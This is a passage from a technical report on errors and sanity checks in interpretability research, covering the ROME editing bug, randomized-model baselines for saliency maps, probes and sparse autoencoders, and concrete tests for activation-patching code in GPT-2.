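In *Incorporating Corrected Implementation of ROME in EasyEdit*, Gupta asked the maintainers of EasyEdit, a popular model-editing library, to include r-ROME, the corrected implementation. They agreed but were busy with a conference deadline. Gupta's team then submitted the code itself, and a maintainer offered to reorganize and rename it. When the team asked for a timeline, a maintainer promised to return to it after 22 May 2024.

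In November 2024, EasyEdit's maintainers announced that they had fixed "computational bugs (related to ROME and MEMIT)". MEMIT is a method related to ROME that spreads many edits over several layers. The maintainers also updated a results table in a survey they had released in January. They didn't identify the bugs, which may or may not include the mixed keys. They attributed the better results partly to improvements in another method, AdaLoRA, so the effect of the fixes is hard to isolate.

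*Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) tests both ROME and r-ROME, the corrected code. This is a form of adoption, but because the correction has a new name, anyone who asks for "ROME" can still get the old formula.

The collapse was still being treated as a fact about ROME in 2026. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) studied how ROME and MEMIT change a model internally. They trained a single mask that removes 10% of the edited layer's weights in GPT-2 XL, and it reversed 82% of ROME edits not seen in training. They conclude that edits suppress the old fact by attracting excessive attention, rather than overwriting it.

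Holmov and colleagues also report that ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and above one million in extreme cases. They cite the *Butterfly effect* paper for the extreme cases but neither diagnosis. They used EasyEdit but don't specify which version of the formula it ran. Their results match the pattern expected from the old formula. Perplexity rose sharply in GPT-2 XL, slightly in Qwen 2.5, and hardly at all in Llama 3.2, the only one of the three models whose tokenizer adds a BOS token.

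If the old formula did run, it could have exaggerated one of the paper's measurements, a signal 35 times its usual size at GPT-2 XL's edited layer. The main conclusion is less likely to be affected, because the same pattern appeared with MEMIT and in Llama 3.2, where the edits did little damage.

*On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) explains the collapse differently. Singh edited GPT-2 XL with ROME, and within 25 sequential edits the model had lost both its earlier edits and unrelated facts. GPT-J collapsed in the same way, but MEMIT held up. Singh attributes the difference to ROME being designed for single edits and MEMIT for many. That explanation is hard to reconcile with r-ROME's results over 5,000 edits, and Singh cites neither diagnosis.

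The mixed keys may not be the cause either. If 1 in 285 facts breaks GPT-2 XL, a random set of 25 has less than a 10% chance of containing one. Singh's results for separate edits to that model also look odd, with 20% success and no unrelated facts kept. Gupta and colleagues measured 99.9% and 75.8% with the faulty code. The scoring rules differ, but a score of zero for unrelated facts after a single edit suggests some other problem in the setup.

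Singh describes an easy mistake to make with EasyEdit. Under one setting, the library restores the original weights before it returns, so a script that generates text afterwards tests the unedited model. Singh avoided this by saving and restoring the weights separately.

*Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) attributes the loss of general abilities under ROME to noise that each edit adds to the weight matrix. That may be correct for the gradual decline, which is not due to the bug alone, since it also occurs with the corrected code.

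### Other corrections and disputes

Researchers have corrected several other results since late 2024, and a bug was the cause in only some of them.

| Work | What changed | Was a bug the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| EasyEdit's survey table | Published scores for several editing methods | Partly |
| *On the Tip of the Tongue* | Results of a revised experiment | Partly: the code normalized the last state twice, but the prompts and questions also changed |
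| Singh | Scores for Singh's own editor | Yes, but the scores barely moved |
| Reblitz-Richardson, fragility | An erratum withdrew a difference between layers | No: the measure ignored the scale of the activations |
| Reblitz-Richardson, refusal | A claimed difference between Llama and OLMo | No: the models reach the decision at different depths |
| Noël | A claim about the causal importance of latents | No: each SAE had its own measurement positions |

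Singh's bug contrasts with ROME's. Singh's editor stores new facts outside the model and uses a series of checks, called gates, to decide whether a stored fact applies to a question. The function that scored existing text used all the gates, but the function that generated text skipped two of them. One of the skipped gates had reduced false matches from 97% to 67% in a separate test, but it was never active in the published runs. After the repair, the editor's score rose from 0.2253 to 0.2283 on GPT-J and from 0.2871 to 0.2891 on Qwen 2.5. Singh considers both changes within noise. The published scores were therefore almost right, although the system had not been running as intended.

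Some apparent replication failures are disputes about how researchers chose what to test. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering language models, found that simple baselines beat SAEs. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) got much better results from existing SAEs for Gemma 2, close to those of LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, but still behind prompting. They labelled the latents using tagged Stack Exchange posts instead of descriptions written by a language model, chose a separate steering strength for each latent, and kept only the 50 best matches that passed a test of steering ability. They did not find a bug in AxBench. Their result shows that some latents steer well, but not that SAEs can steer towards any concept a user chooses.

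A problem with SAE evaluation could affect more papers. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE can score well by reconstructing one dominant direction in the activations while reconstructing everything else poorly. Latents chosen for their large ablation effects often reconstruct that direction, and they change when researchers retrain the SAE with a different random seed. A paper that presents such latents as important may not replicate even if its code has no errors.

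### Two fields that measured the damage

Brain imaging research was also affected by both a misleading method and a bug. *Cluster failure* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2016) applied three standard software packages for functional MRI to scans of healthy people at rest, comparing random groups with no real difference between them. The packages should have found a false difference in 5% of analyses, but under some common settings they did so in up to 70%. Most of the excess came from a wrong assumption about how signals in neighbouring parts of the brain are related. One of the packages also contained a bug that had gone unnoticed for 15 years.

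The paper originally questioned the validity of some 40,000 studies. The team later corrected that statement, and Nichols estimated that about 3,500 papers had used the riskiest settings. Those papers used a doubtful method, but many of their findings may be true.

In structural biology, Geoffrey Chang's laboratory published protein structures with the wrong handedness because an in-house program had swapped two columns of X-ray data, reversing a sign. The laboratory retracted five papers after another group published a conflicting structure of a related protein. The journalist Greg Miller reported in *Science* in 2006 that 364 publications had cited the earliest of the five, from 2001. Miller also found that researchers whose experiments contradicted the structure had trouble getting their work published.

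ROME's error lasted roughly until people started editing one model many times. Chang's lasted five years, and the imaging bug lasted fifteen. Correcting the latter two depended on an outside standard: the imaging researchers had data with no real effect in it, and the biologists had an independent structure of a similar protein. Interpretability researchers often lack both kinds of check.

### How common are such errors?

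None of the researchers who documented these cases estimates how many interpretability papers contain an error that changes a result, and the field seems to have no equivalent of Nichols's count. Dumas refers to silent bugs in "many interpretability experiments" after the transformers 4.54 update but names none of the experiments, so readers cannot trace those errors into later papers. Noël's audit covered only five papers and found an unreported measurement condition, which does not prove a mistake.

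The known cases can't be used to estimate an error rate either, because they come from dramatic failures like ROME's and from a few researchers who audited their own work and published what they found. Careful researchers can therefore appear to make more errors than others.

Estimating how often errors change published conclusions would require a fairly large random sample of papers and a fixed rule for deciding when an error changes a conclusion. Even with 50 papers, finding serious errors in 5 would give a rate of 10% with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 22%. Rerunning each paper's code would not be enough, because ROME's original code reproduces the collapse reliably. Someone would have to compare the code with the formula it is supposed to implement.

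## What do randomized models reveal about interpretability methods?

The brain-imaging researchers exposed their software's errors by using scans in which there was nothing to find. Interpretability researchers can run a similar test on any network by replacing its learned values with random numbers and repeating the analysis. If a method gives the same explanation for the trained network and the random one, the explanation can't show what the network learned.

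Suppose the sentiment probe on GPT-2 small scores 88%. If a probe on a copy with random weights scores 52%, the trained model's activations contain information about sentiment that the random copy's don't. If it scores 85%, most of the information the probe uses was available without training the model, probably because the activations still reveal which words are in the review. The 88% would still be correct, but it wouldn't support the claim that the model learned to represent sentiment.

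Researchers can randomize several parts of an experiment, and each tests a different claim.

| What is random | What stays the same | What equal results would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | The architecture, the text and the analysis | The finding doesn't depend on anything the model learned |
| The labels the model learns from | The architecture and the inputs | The explanation doesn't depend on how inputs relate to their true labels |
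| The labels a probe learns from | The trained model and its activations | The probe can fit arbitrary labels, so its accuracy says little about the activations |
| The directions in an SAE's dictionary | The trained model and its activations | A good score doesn't require learned directions |
| The patterns of text that activate each latent | The trained model and its activations | A good score doesn't require learned activation patterns |

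### A dead salmon and a picture of a bird

In the most famous test of this kind, described in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 places each have a 5% chance of a false positive, about 500 will look significant in any scan.

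The paper reports the same effect in a BERT language model with random weights. Across 300 film-review sentences, some of the main directions of variation in the model's layers correlated with the sentiment labels at the usual 5% level. Correcting for the number of tests would remove these correlations. According to the paper, the harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but not compared with a randomized network.

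In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found such cases in methods already in wide use. A saliency map marks the pixels that matter most to an image classifier's output. The simplest kind is the gradient, $\partial S/\partial x$, which measures how much the score $S$ for a class changes when each pixel $x$ changes slightly. Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights of Inception v3, a trained image classifier, in 17 steps from output to input. After each step, they compared the new saliency map with the original.

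| Method | How it makes the map | What happened as the weights became random |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures the effect of each pixel on the score | The map changed |
| GradCAM | Weights the last convolutional layer's outputs by their gradients | The map changed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Computes the gradient but drops negative values on the way back | The map hardly changed |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the two previous maps | The map hardly changed |
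| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | Multiply gradients by the pixel values | The map looked similar, but its signs changed |

For the last two methods, the result depends on the metric. A viewer could still make out a bird in the maps after several blocks of the network were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. When the signs were included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the randomization began. The bird remained visible because these methods multiply the gradient by the image. A black pixel has the value 0, so its saliency is 0 whatever the gradient is. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, even random gradients produce a map shaped like the digit.

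Guided Backpropagation produced maps that looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that needs no model or training data. Adebayo and colleagues showed how this can happen in a network with one layer of filters. The pattern of active filter units near a pixel determines the gradient there. That pattern changes at edges and stays the same in uniform areas, so the map shows edges even if the filter is random.

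They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the training images. Accuracy on new images was no better than guessing, but Guided Backpropagation still marked most of each digit as relevant.

A method that fails these randomization tests can't help find the kind of error this report covers. If a script never loaded the trained weights, Guided Backpropagation would still produce a plausible image of a bird.

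### Criticism of the saliency test

A method can pass the randomization test and still explain the model badly. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive methods should satisfy. For example, a useless method could add up all the weights, use the total as a random seed and colour the pixels at random. It would pass because its map would change completely whenever the weights changed.

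*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified gradient × input and a related method, layer-wise relevance propagation, to pass tests that randomize a model's weights. In the new maps, much of a bird's outline disappears when the weights are random. The maps depend more on the weights, but that doesn't make them more accurate for the trained model.

The test can also be too harsh. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the task is a confounder. For example, if every image contains one bird against an empty sky, two very different networks may both give maps of the bird because there is little else to highlight. On tasks the paper introduces to deal with this problem, Guided Backpropagation did as well as the ordinary gradient. The original verdict against it may therefore be partly due to the images.

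The result of a randomization test also depends on the metric. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods with unmodified gradients respond to random weights. One quality score, which measures how badly a map predicts the effect of changing the input, got much worse from the second or third randomized layer onward. Another, which measures how much the map changes when the input changes slightly, hardly changed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network* (2022) criticizes the order of randomization.

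Researchers still use the test and sometimes overinterpret its results. A low correlation between a method's maps before and after randomization shows only that the maps depend on the weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found a low correlation and took it to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

### Control tasks for probes

A probe has its own weights, so it can learn a task that the model never learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this by giving the probe a meaningless control task. For part-of-speech tagging, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word appeared. For example, "cat" might always be tagged as a preposition. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so the probe has to memorize the tag of each word. Hewitt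 and Liang call the difference between the probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task its selectivity.

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

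All three probes score about equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could learn almost any labelling of the words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help.

Control tasks can also reveal a difference that a comparison with a randomized model misses. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe scored 96.6%, barely more than the 96.3% it scored on an untrained network that received the same word vectors. But selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network, so the similar accuracies don't show that the second layer learned nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang argue that the untrained network preserves each word's identity, which the probe can use to predict the word's usual tag. Word identity is harder to read from the second layer,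 so a probe that scores 96.6% there must be using information other than word identity.

The method's weak point is its assumption that only the probe can learn the random tags. Each random tag depends on the word, which the activations encode. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which prompts the model to do the tagging itself, ran into this problem. Its method reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. Selectivity is therefore most useful for comparing similar probes on the same activations.

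Some recent studies design a control to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The paper's strictest control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC exceeded this control's by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, and all 50 probes beat the control, so they were detecting more than position.

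A control can beat chance without matching the real result. *LLMs Explain't* predicted human-written lists of word properties from BERT's embeddings, then repeated the test with the properties shuffled. The text describes the shuffled scores as nearly the same as the originals, but the paper's table lists a shuffled score of 0.10 against an original 0.25 on one dataset, and 0.30 against 0.74 on another. Another control, which replaced each word's category with a random one, as if a dog were a kind of vehicle, is better evidence for the paper's argument. It lowered the score on the first dataset only from 0.25 to 0.23, although some of this stability is expected because the words' other properties stayed correct.

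### Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether common SAE scores distinguish trained language models from random ones. They trained SAEs in the usual way on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and of four altered versions of each model.

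| Version | What changes |
|---|---|
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | Every weight is random, but each matrix keeps its trained mean and variance |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | The same, except that the token embeddings and output matrix keep their trained values |
| Step 0 | The weights are the random ones from which Pythia's training actually started |
| Control | The weights are the trained ones, but every token gets a new random vector each time it appears |

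The control shows what an SAE's results look like when it fails. Even the same word has a different vector each time it appears, so the SAE has nothing consistent to find.

Heap and colleagues scored each SAE by sampling 100 latents and having Llama 3.1 70B describe each one from texts that strongly activated it. They then gave the model texts with some tokens marked, and it used the description to predict whether those tokens activated the latent. The score is the AUROC of these predictions. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. Reconstruction measures were also generally much closer between trained and randomized models than between either and the control.

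The overlap was weaker in small models. Randomized versions of Pythia-70M scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and randomized models narrowed as the models grew. An earlier study of one-layer transformers also found that these scores separated trained models from random ones. The result therefore doesn't hold for all SAEs, but it still matters because the models people most want to interpret are large.

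The result did not depend much on how the SAEs were trained. Heap and colleagues got similar results with a billion training tokens instead of 100 million on the two models where they tried it. On Pythia-1B, they also trained SAEs with a dictionary only twice the length of the activation vector, instead of 64 times, and 4 active latents per token instead of 32. These SAEs reconstructed activations clearly worse, but their descriptions scored about as well. A good description score therefore doesn't show that the SAE reconstructs activations well, just as it doesn't show that the model was trained.

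The trained and random models did differ in the kinds of latents their SAEs found. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, counted over its strongest examples. With a base-2 logarithm, the entropy is 0 for a latent that responds to a single token and 3 for one that responds equally to eight tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomized models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way.

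In Pythia-6.9B, a latent from layer 8 of the trained model responded to "Development" and "Authority" in texts about economic development. Latents from the random versions responded to "papers", "trainers" or "small". One responded to "Stark", whether in Starkville, Tony Stark or the company Stark Raving Solutions, and its automatic description was nouns for people or entities with authority over something. A latent that responds to one word is easy to describe and easy to check, so it can get a high score even when no learned computation produces it.

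The control had the highest entropy of all, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of meaning. The trained models stood out because some of their latents had both high entropy and good descriptions. Heap and colleagues therefore claim that average description scores don't show whether SAEs find anything in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing.

### Partly random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized part of the SAE. They began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They built each activation vector from about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Some directions appeared far more often than others, as features do in practice. They then trained four types of SAE on these vectors, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time to match the data.

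All four types of SAE (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all activity, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while missing nearly all the rare directions. Uneven frequencies can't be the whole explanation, because when every direction was equally common, BatchTopK still explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them.

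For the second experiment, they trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with some parameters held at or near their random starting values. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how strongly each latent responds to an activation vector, and a decoder, which holds the latents' directions. The frozen-decoder version keeps its random directions fixed. The frozen-encoder version keeps its random encoder weights fixed, so it can learn directions and thresholds but not which patterns each latent responds to. In the soft-frozen version, each direction can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

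The paper reports that these baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The interpretability score measures how accurately a language model can predict, from a description of a latent, which texts activate it. Sparse probing measures how well the single best latent identifies a concept such as sentiment. Causal editing swaps latents between cities such as Paris and Tokyo and checks whether the model changes its answer about the country but not the language.

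Those three matches don't belong to the same baseline. The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents.

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen version came close to the trained SAE on interpretability and editing, and the frozen decoder came close on probing, but no baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each result comes from only three training runs, so a non-significant difference doesn't show that two SAEs are equally good.

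The soft-frozen version also isn't very random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned part 0.6 times its length, and that part can point straight at a real feature. The direction's similarity to the feature is then about 0.6, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any soft-frozen direction could reach a given feature is below $10^{-315}$, but this rules out only similarities of 0.8 or more. Their stricter test, which raised the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, is more convincing because the probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681.

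Some of the close matches on causal editing reflect the metric more than the SAEs. The score averages whether the intended fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same. An edit that does nothing gets 0 on the first and 1 on the second, so it scores 0.5, and the frozen decoder's 0.554 is only a little better. On layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and was exactly at chance in probing, but it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. When a dictionary that has failed entirely scores this close to one that works normally, almost any baseline will look competitive.

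Sparse probing has a problem similar to the one in the salmon study. The researcher picks the best of 73,728 latents for each concept, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that some latents in a dictionary this large will align with a concept by chance. The trained SAE still scored higher on layer 19 of Gemma, with 0.806 against 0.758 for the best BatchTopK baseline.

The two SAE studies support the conclusion that a high score on these benchmarks doesn't show that an SAE found features the model learned. They don't support the broader claim that SAEs are no better than random. A large gap between the SAE and the baselines would be better evidence of learned features, and Korznikov and colleagues recommend reporting that gap separately for each metric.

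### Is structure in a random network a false finding?

A random network isn't an empty one. It still receives real text, and its activations still depend on that text. Heap and colleagues raise this objection to their own test. Suppose an input vector $x$ is a sum of a few directions from a large set, so that $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

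$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The output is also a sum of a few directions. The directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but the sparse list $z$ is the same, so an SAE may be able to find it. On this view, the SAE correctly describes real structure, and the mistake is to attribute that structure to training.

Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, which may strengthen the effect. When Heap and colleagues passed ordinary word vectors through a small random network, SAEs needed fewer active latents to reach the same accuracy. They leave open whether random transformers mostly preserve existing structure or add their own. Adebayo and colleagues similarly note that image networks with random weights can be useful for tasks such as removing noise, so an explanation that ignores the weights might still be informative about the architecture.

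The sensible response is to measure how much training adds. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does this by comparing a trained model with $B$ random versions. If $k$ of them score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+k}{1+B}$$

If 5 of 100 random versions match the trained model, $p$ is 6/101, or about 0.06. Twenty versions are enough to reach the usual 5% threshold, but only if none of them matches.

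The paper trained sentiment probes on every layer of BERT and on 100 randomized copies. Probes on every trained layer scored well above chance, but none did significantly better than those on the random copies, although the advantage grew in later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The paper points out that the other layers still contain this information, since much of it comes from the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers.

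In the third test, linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's representations of their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. In this test, the random copies kept the trained embeddings, and passing those through random layers reduced the figure to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings and ended up clearly ahead of the random ones. The trained layers therefore added some geographical information, but a comparison with guessing would have greatly overstated their contribution.

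### Explanations as statistical estimates

Beating a random model doesn't make an explanation correct, because several incompatible explanations may beat it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers this the deeper problem and proposes to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. In this view, an explanation $e$ is a simplified stand-in for the network that tries to answer a set of questions about it. Its error is

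$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q))\big]$$

Here $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the true answer to question $q$ about the network, $S_e(q)$ is the answer derived from the explanation, $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are, and $\mu$ specifies how often each question comes up. A question might be "What would the output be if this attention head were off?" The problem is identifiable if exactly one of the permitted explanations has the lowest error.

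The paper gives a tiny example in which three different circuits pass the same test. A network copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, into two units, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher tests a circuit by setting everything outside it to 0 and checking that the output is still right. The circuit containing only $A$, the one containing only $B$, and the one containing both all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't single one out, since $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable. In a larger network, comparing the circuits to a random baseline wouldn't single one out either, because all three would beat it.

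More questions help rule out wrong circuits. If the researcher sets $A$ to 0 in the full network, the output is still correct because $B$ takes over, but the circuit with only $A$ wrongly predicts that the output will always be 0. Setting $B$ to 0 rules out the circuit with only $B$ in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both.

The paper asks researchers to state which questions their explanation is meant to answer, report its error and uncertainty, and compare it with a suitable random model. It also asks them to report all explanations that fit equally well. Researchers can still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, but stating the questions makes that choice visible. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to come up with hypotheses.

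According to the paper, many existing improvements to interpretability methods, including limits on a probe's capacity and random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This is its response to the possible objection that the field needs better methods rather than more statistics. The description of the history is fair, but it doesn't show that researchers would have found these remedies sooner with the general framework.

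Many random comparisons take little compute, but they have to suit the method. The paper suggests rotating the activations at random, for example. This is a reasonable test for an SAE trained on the original activations, but it is uninformative for a linear probe trained afresh on the rotated ones, because the probe adjusts to the rotation.

### Bugs that a randomized model misses

A randomized model can expose a pipeline error that leaks the answer into the activations. In the earlier example, the script was supposed to predict " Paris" but read the activation at " Paris" itself. A random network's activations still encode that token's identity, so the probe would do well on a random network too, and the researcher would know something was wrong.

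Many other bugs affect the trained and random models equally. If the labels are in the wrong order, probes on both models will score about 50%. The researcher sees no difference and concludes that the model learned nothing about sentiment. Comparing predictions and labels with mismatched shapes has the same result. Only a positive control, a case where the effect is known to be present, would show that the pipeline couldn't have detected anything.

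Other shared bugs leave a convincing gap. Hewitt and Liang's results on a different task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, show how using the wrong layer can do this.

| Activations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | 89.7% |
| ELMo, second layer | 84.5% |
| Untrained network | 79.9% |

A researcher might mean to read the first layer but get the second because of an indexing error. The probe still beats the untrained network by 4.6 points, so the result passes the comparison. The researcher then reports 84.5% for the first layer, which would have scored 89.7%. The same can happen if the hook copies an MLP's output instead of the residual stream, since a trained MLP's output is often more informative than a random one's.

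The randomization can fail silently as well. If a script randomizes the weights but loads cached activations from the trained model, both runs give identical results and a good method seems to fail the test. Exact agreement is a warning sign, because two different sets of weights should almost never produce it.

A poorly chosen random baseline can also mislead. Heap and colleagues found that Pythia's original starting weights resembled the trained model less than re-randomized weights did, especially in the size of the SAE activations in larger models. They suspect that the starting weights differ in scale from the trained ones, whereas re-randomizing preserved the scale. A method that responds only to the size of the activations could therefore pass a test against the starting weights. Random directions can instead make a baseline too hard to beat, as they did in Qwen, where a few huge entries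 made nearly every direction look like a match.

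## Which checks catch which errors?

A broken hook can ruin the results for both a trained model and a randomly initialized one, so comparing the two may not reveal the bug. Researchers can catch many such bugs with tests whose correct result follows from how a transformer works, regardless of what the model has learned. GPT-2 small is a good model to start with because each test takes only a few short runs.

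### Seven tests with known results

The tests below use two prompts, "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Poland is", which GPT-2 splits into five tokens each. Block numbers start at 0.

| Test | Expected result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Give the same token IDs to the script's model and to Hugging Face's | In fp32, no logit differs by 0.0001 or more | Both programs should do the same arithmetic |
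| 2. Attach a hook that returns the activation unchanged | Identical logits | The hook changes nothing |
| 3. Save an activation from the France run and patch it into a second France run | Identical logits | The new vector equals the one it replaces |
| 4. Patch the France run's residual stream after block 8 into the Poland run, at all five positions | The France run's logits | Later blocks receive nothing except the residual stream |
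| 5. Apply the logit lens to the last block's output | The model's own logits | The model applies the same normalization and output matrix |
| 6. Add up the embeddings and every attention and MLP output through block 8 | The residual stream after block 8 | Each block only adds to the stream |
| 7. Save the activation at " France", then change " is" to " was" | The same activation at " France" | A token can't attend to later tokens |

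A hook that never runs still passes tests 2 and 3, so the researcher should also replace the activation with zeros and confirm that the logits change. TransformerLens has a separate phase for hooks in its checks of supported models. According to its debugging guide, a failure in that phase means that either the code never attached the hook or the hook is acting on a tensor that another operation has replaced.

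Test 3 covers more of the script than test 2, because the script has to save a vector, find it again and write it back. Test 3 fails if the script saves the vector after block 7 and writes it after block 8. Two patching studies, *RouteVerify* (2026) and *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), include such self-patches. *RouteVerify* also repeats runs without a patch, which shows whether the outputs vary between identical runs.

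Test 4 has to patch every position, because if the script patches only the last token, blocks 9 to 11 can still read " Poland" from an earlier position. The last block is an exception, because no later step moves information between positions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used this exception to check its patching code on Mamba-130M, a small language model that isn't a transformer. Patching one position after the last block restored exactly 100% of the logit difference. Patching one block earlier restored 97.5% on one task and 98.4% on another, so a test with a 5% tolerance would have accepted the wrong block.

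Test 5 follows from the definition of the logit lens. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), which introduced the method, points out that the last vectors are the output logits in another form. On Gemma 2, the script also has to apply the final softcap before comparing.

In test 6, the embedding term for GPT-2 must include the position embedding as well as the token embedding. A script that adds up attention heads one by one must also add the attention layer's output bias, which belongs to no single head. Reblitz-Richardson's ratio of 3.05 shows why the sum needs an upper limit as well as a lower one. Comparing the two vectors entry by entry is stricter, because it catches errors that cancel out in a total.

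Test 7 needs to be paired with a second test, in which the researcher changes " France" itself and checks that the saved activation changes. A script that reads one token too late fails Test 7, and a script that reads one token too early fails the second test, so together they identify the position. The replacement must have the same number of tokens as " France", because a change in length can shift the activations slightly.

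*Human Interventions as Labels* used both versions. Each pair of prompts had the same instruction, followed by different descriptions of a workspace. The two prompts had to give identical activations at the last token of the instruction, so a probe that distinguished them there would have revealed a bug. Different prompts had to give different activations at the last token of the whole prompt, and this second check exposed the faulty OLMo-3 port.

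### What nnterp tests when it loads a model

Dumas' library nnterp automatically checks that modules return arrays of the expected shape, that attention probabilities add up to 1, that interventions change the output, and that skipping layers preserves causality. Tests like these caught the change in transformers 4.54.

According to *Model Validation & Testing*, a page of NDIF's nnterp documentation, the attention test runs only if the user requests access to attention probabilities. nnterp also skips some tests if the user sets it not to load the weights immediately. Users can run the test suite by hand on a toy model of the same architecture, which is faster. nnterp warns users if their versions of transformers and nnsight have not been tested.

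Dumas describes the tests as sanity checks rather than formal guarantees, and warns that subtle bugs in attention hooks or module identification may persist. The tests could miss a mix-up between an MLP's output and the residual stream, because the two have the same shape and changing either one changes the model's output. NDIF adds that a model may transform its attention probabilities after the point where nnterp reads them. The documentation's assurance that a successfully loaded model is "probably working correctly" is therefore reasonable for the library but not enough for a research result.

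The tests also don't cover how a researcher measures an answer. The library's helper for tracking answers adds up the probabilities of each word's first token, with and without a leading space. For "London" and "Lyon", this can mean tracking " London", "Lon", " Lyo" and "Ly". The helper does what its documentation describes, but "Lon" and "Ly" can also begin other words.

### Tests of the analysis

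None of these tests involves the labels, the probe or the score. For the sentiment study, a positive control could be to use the activation at a review's last token to predict whether the review ends in an exclamation mark. The activation depends on that token, so the probe should score close to 100%. If it scores 50%, the researcher can't trust a score of 50% for sentiment.

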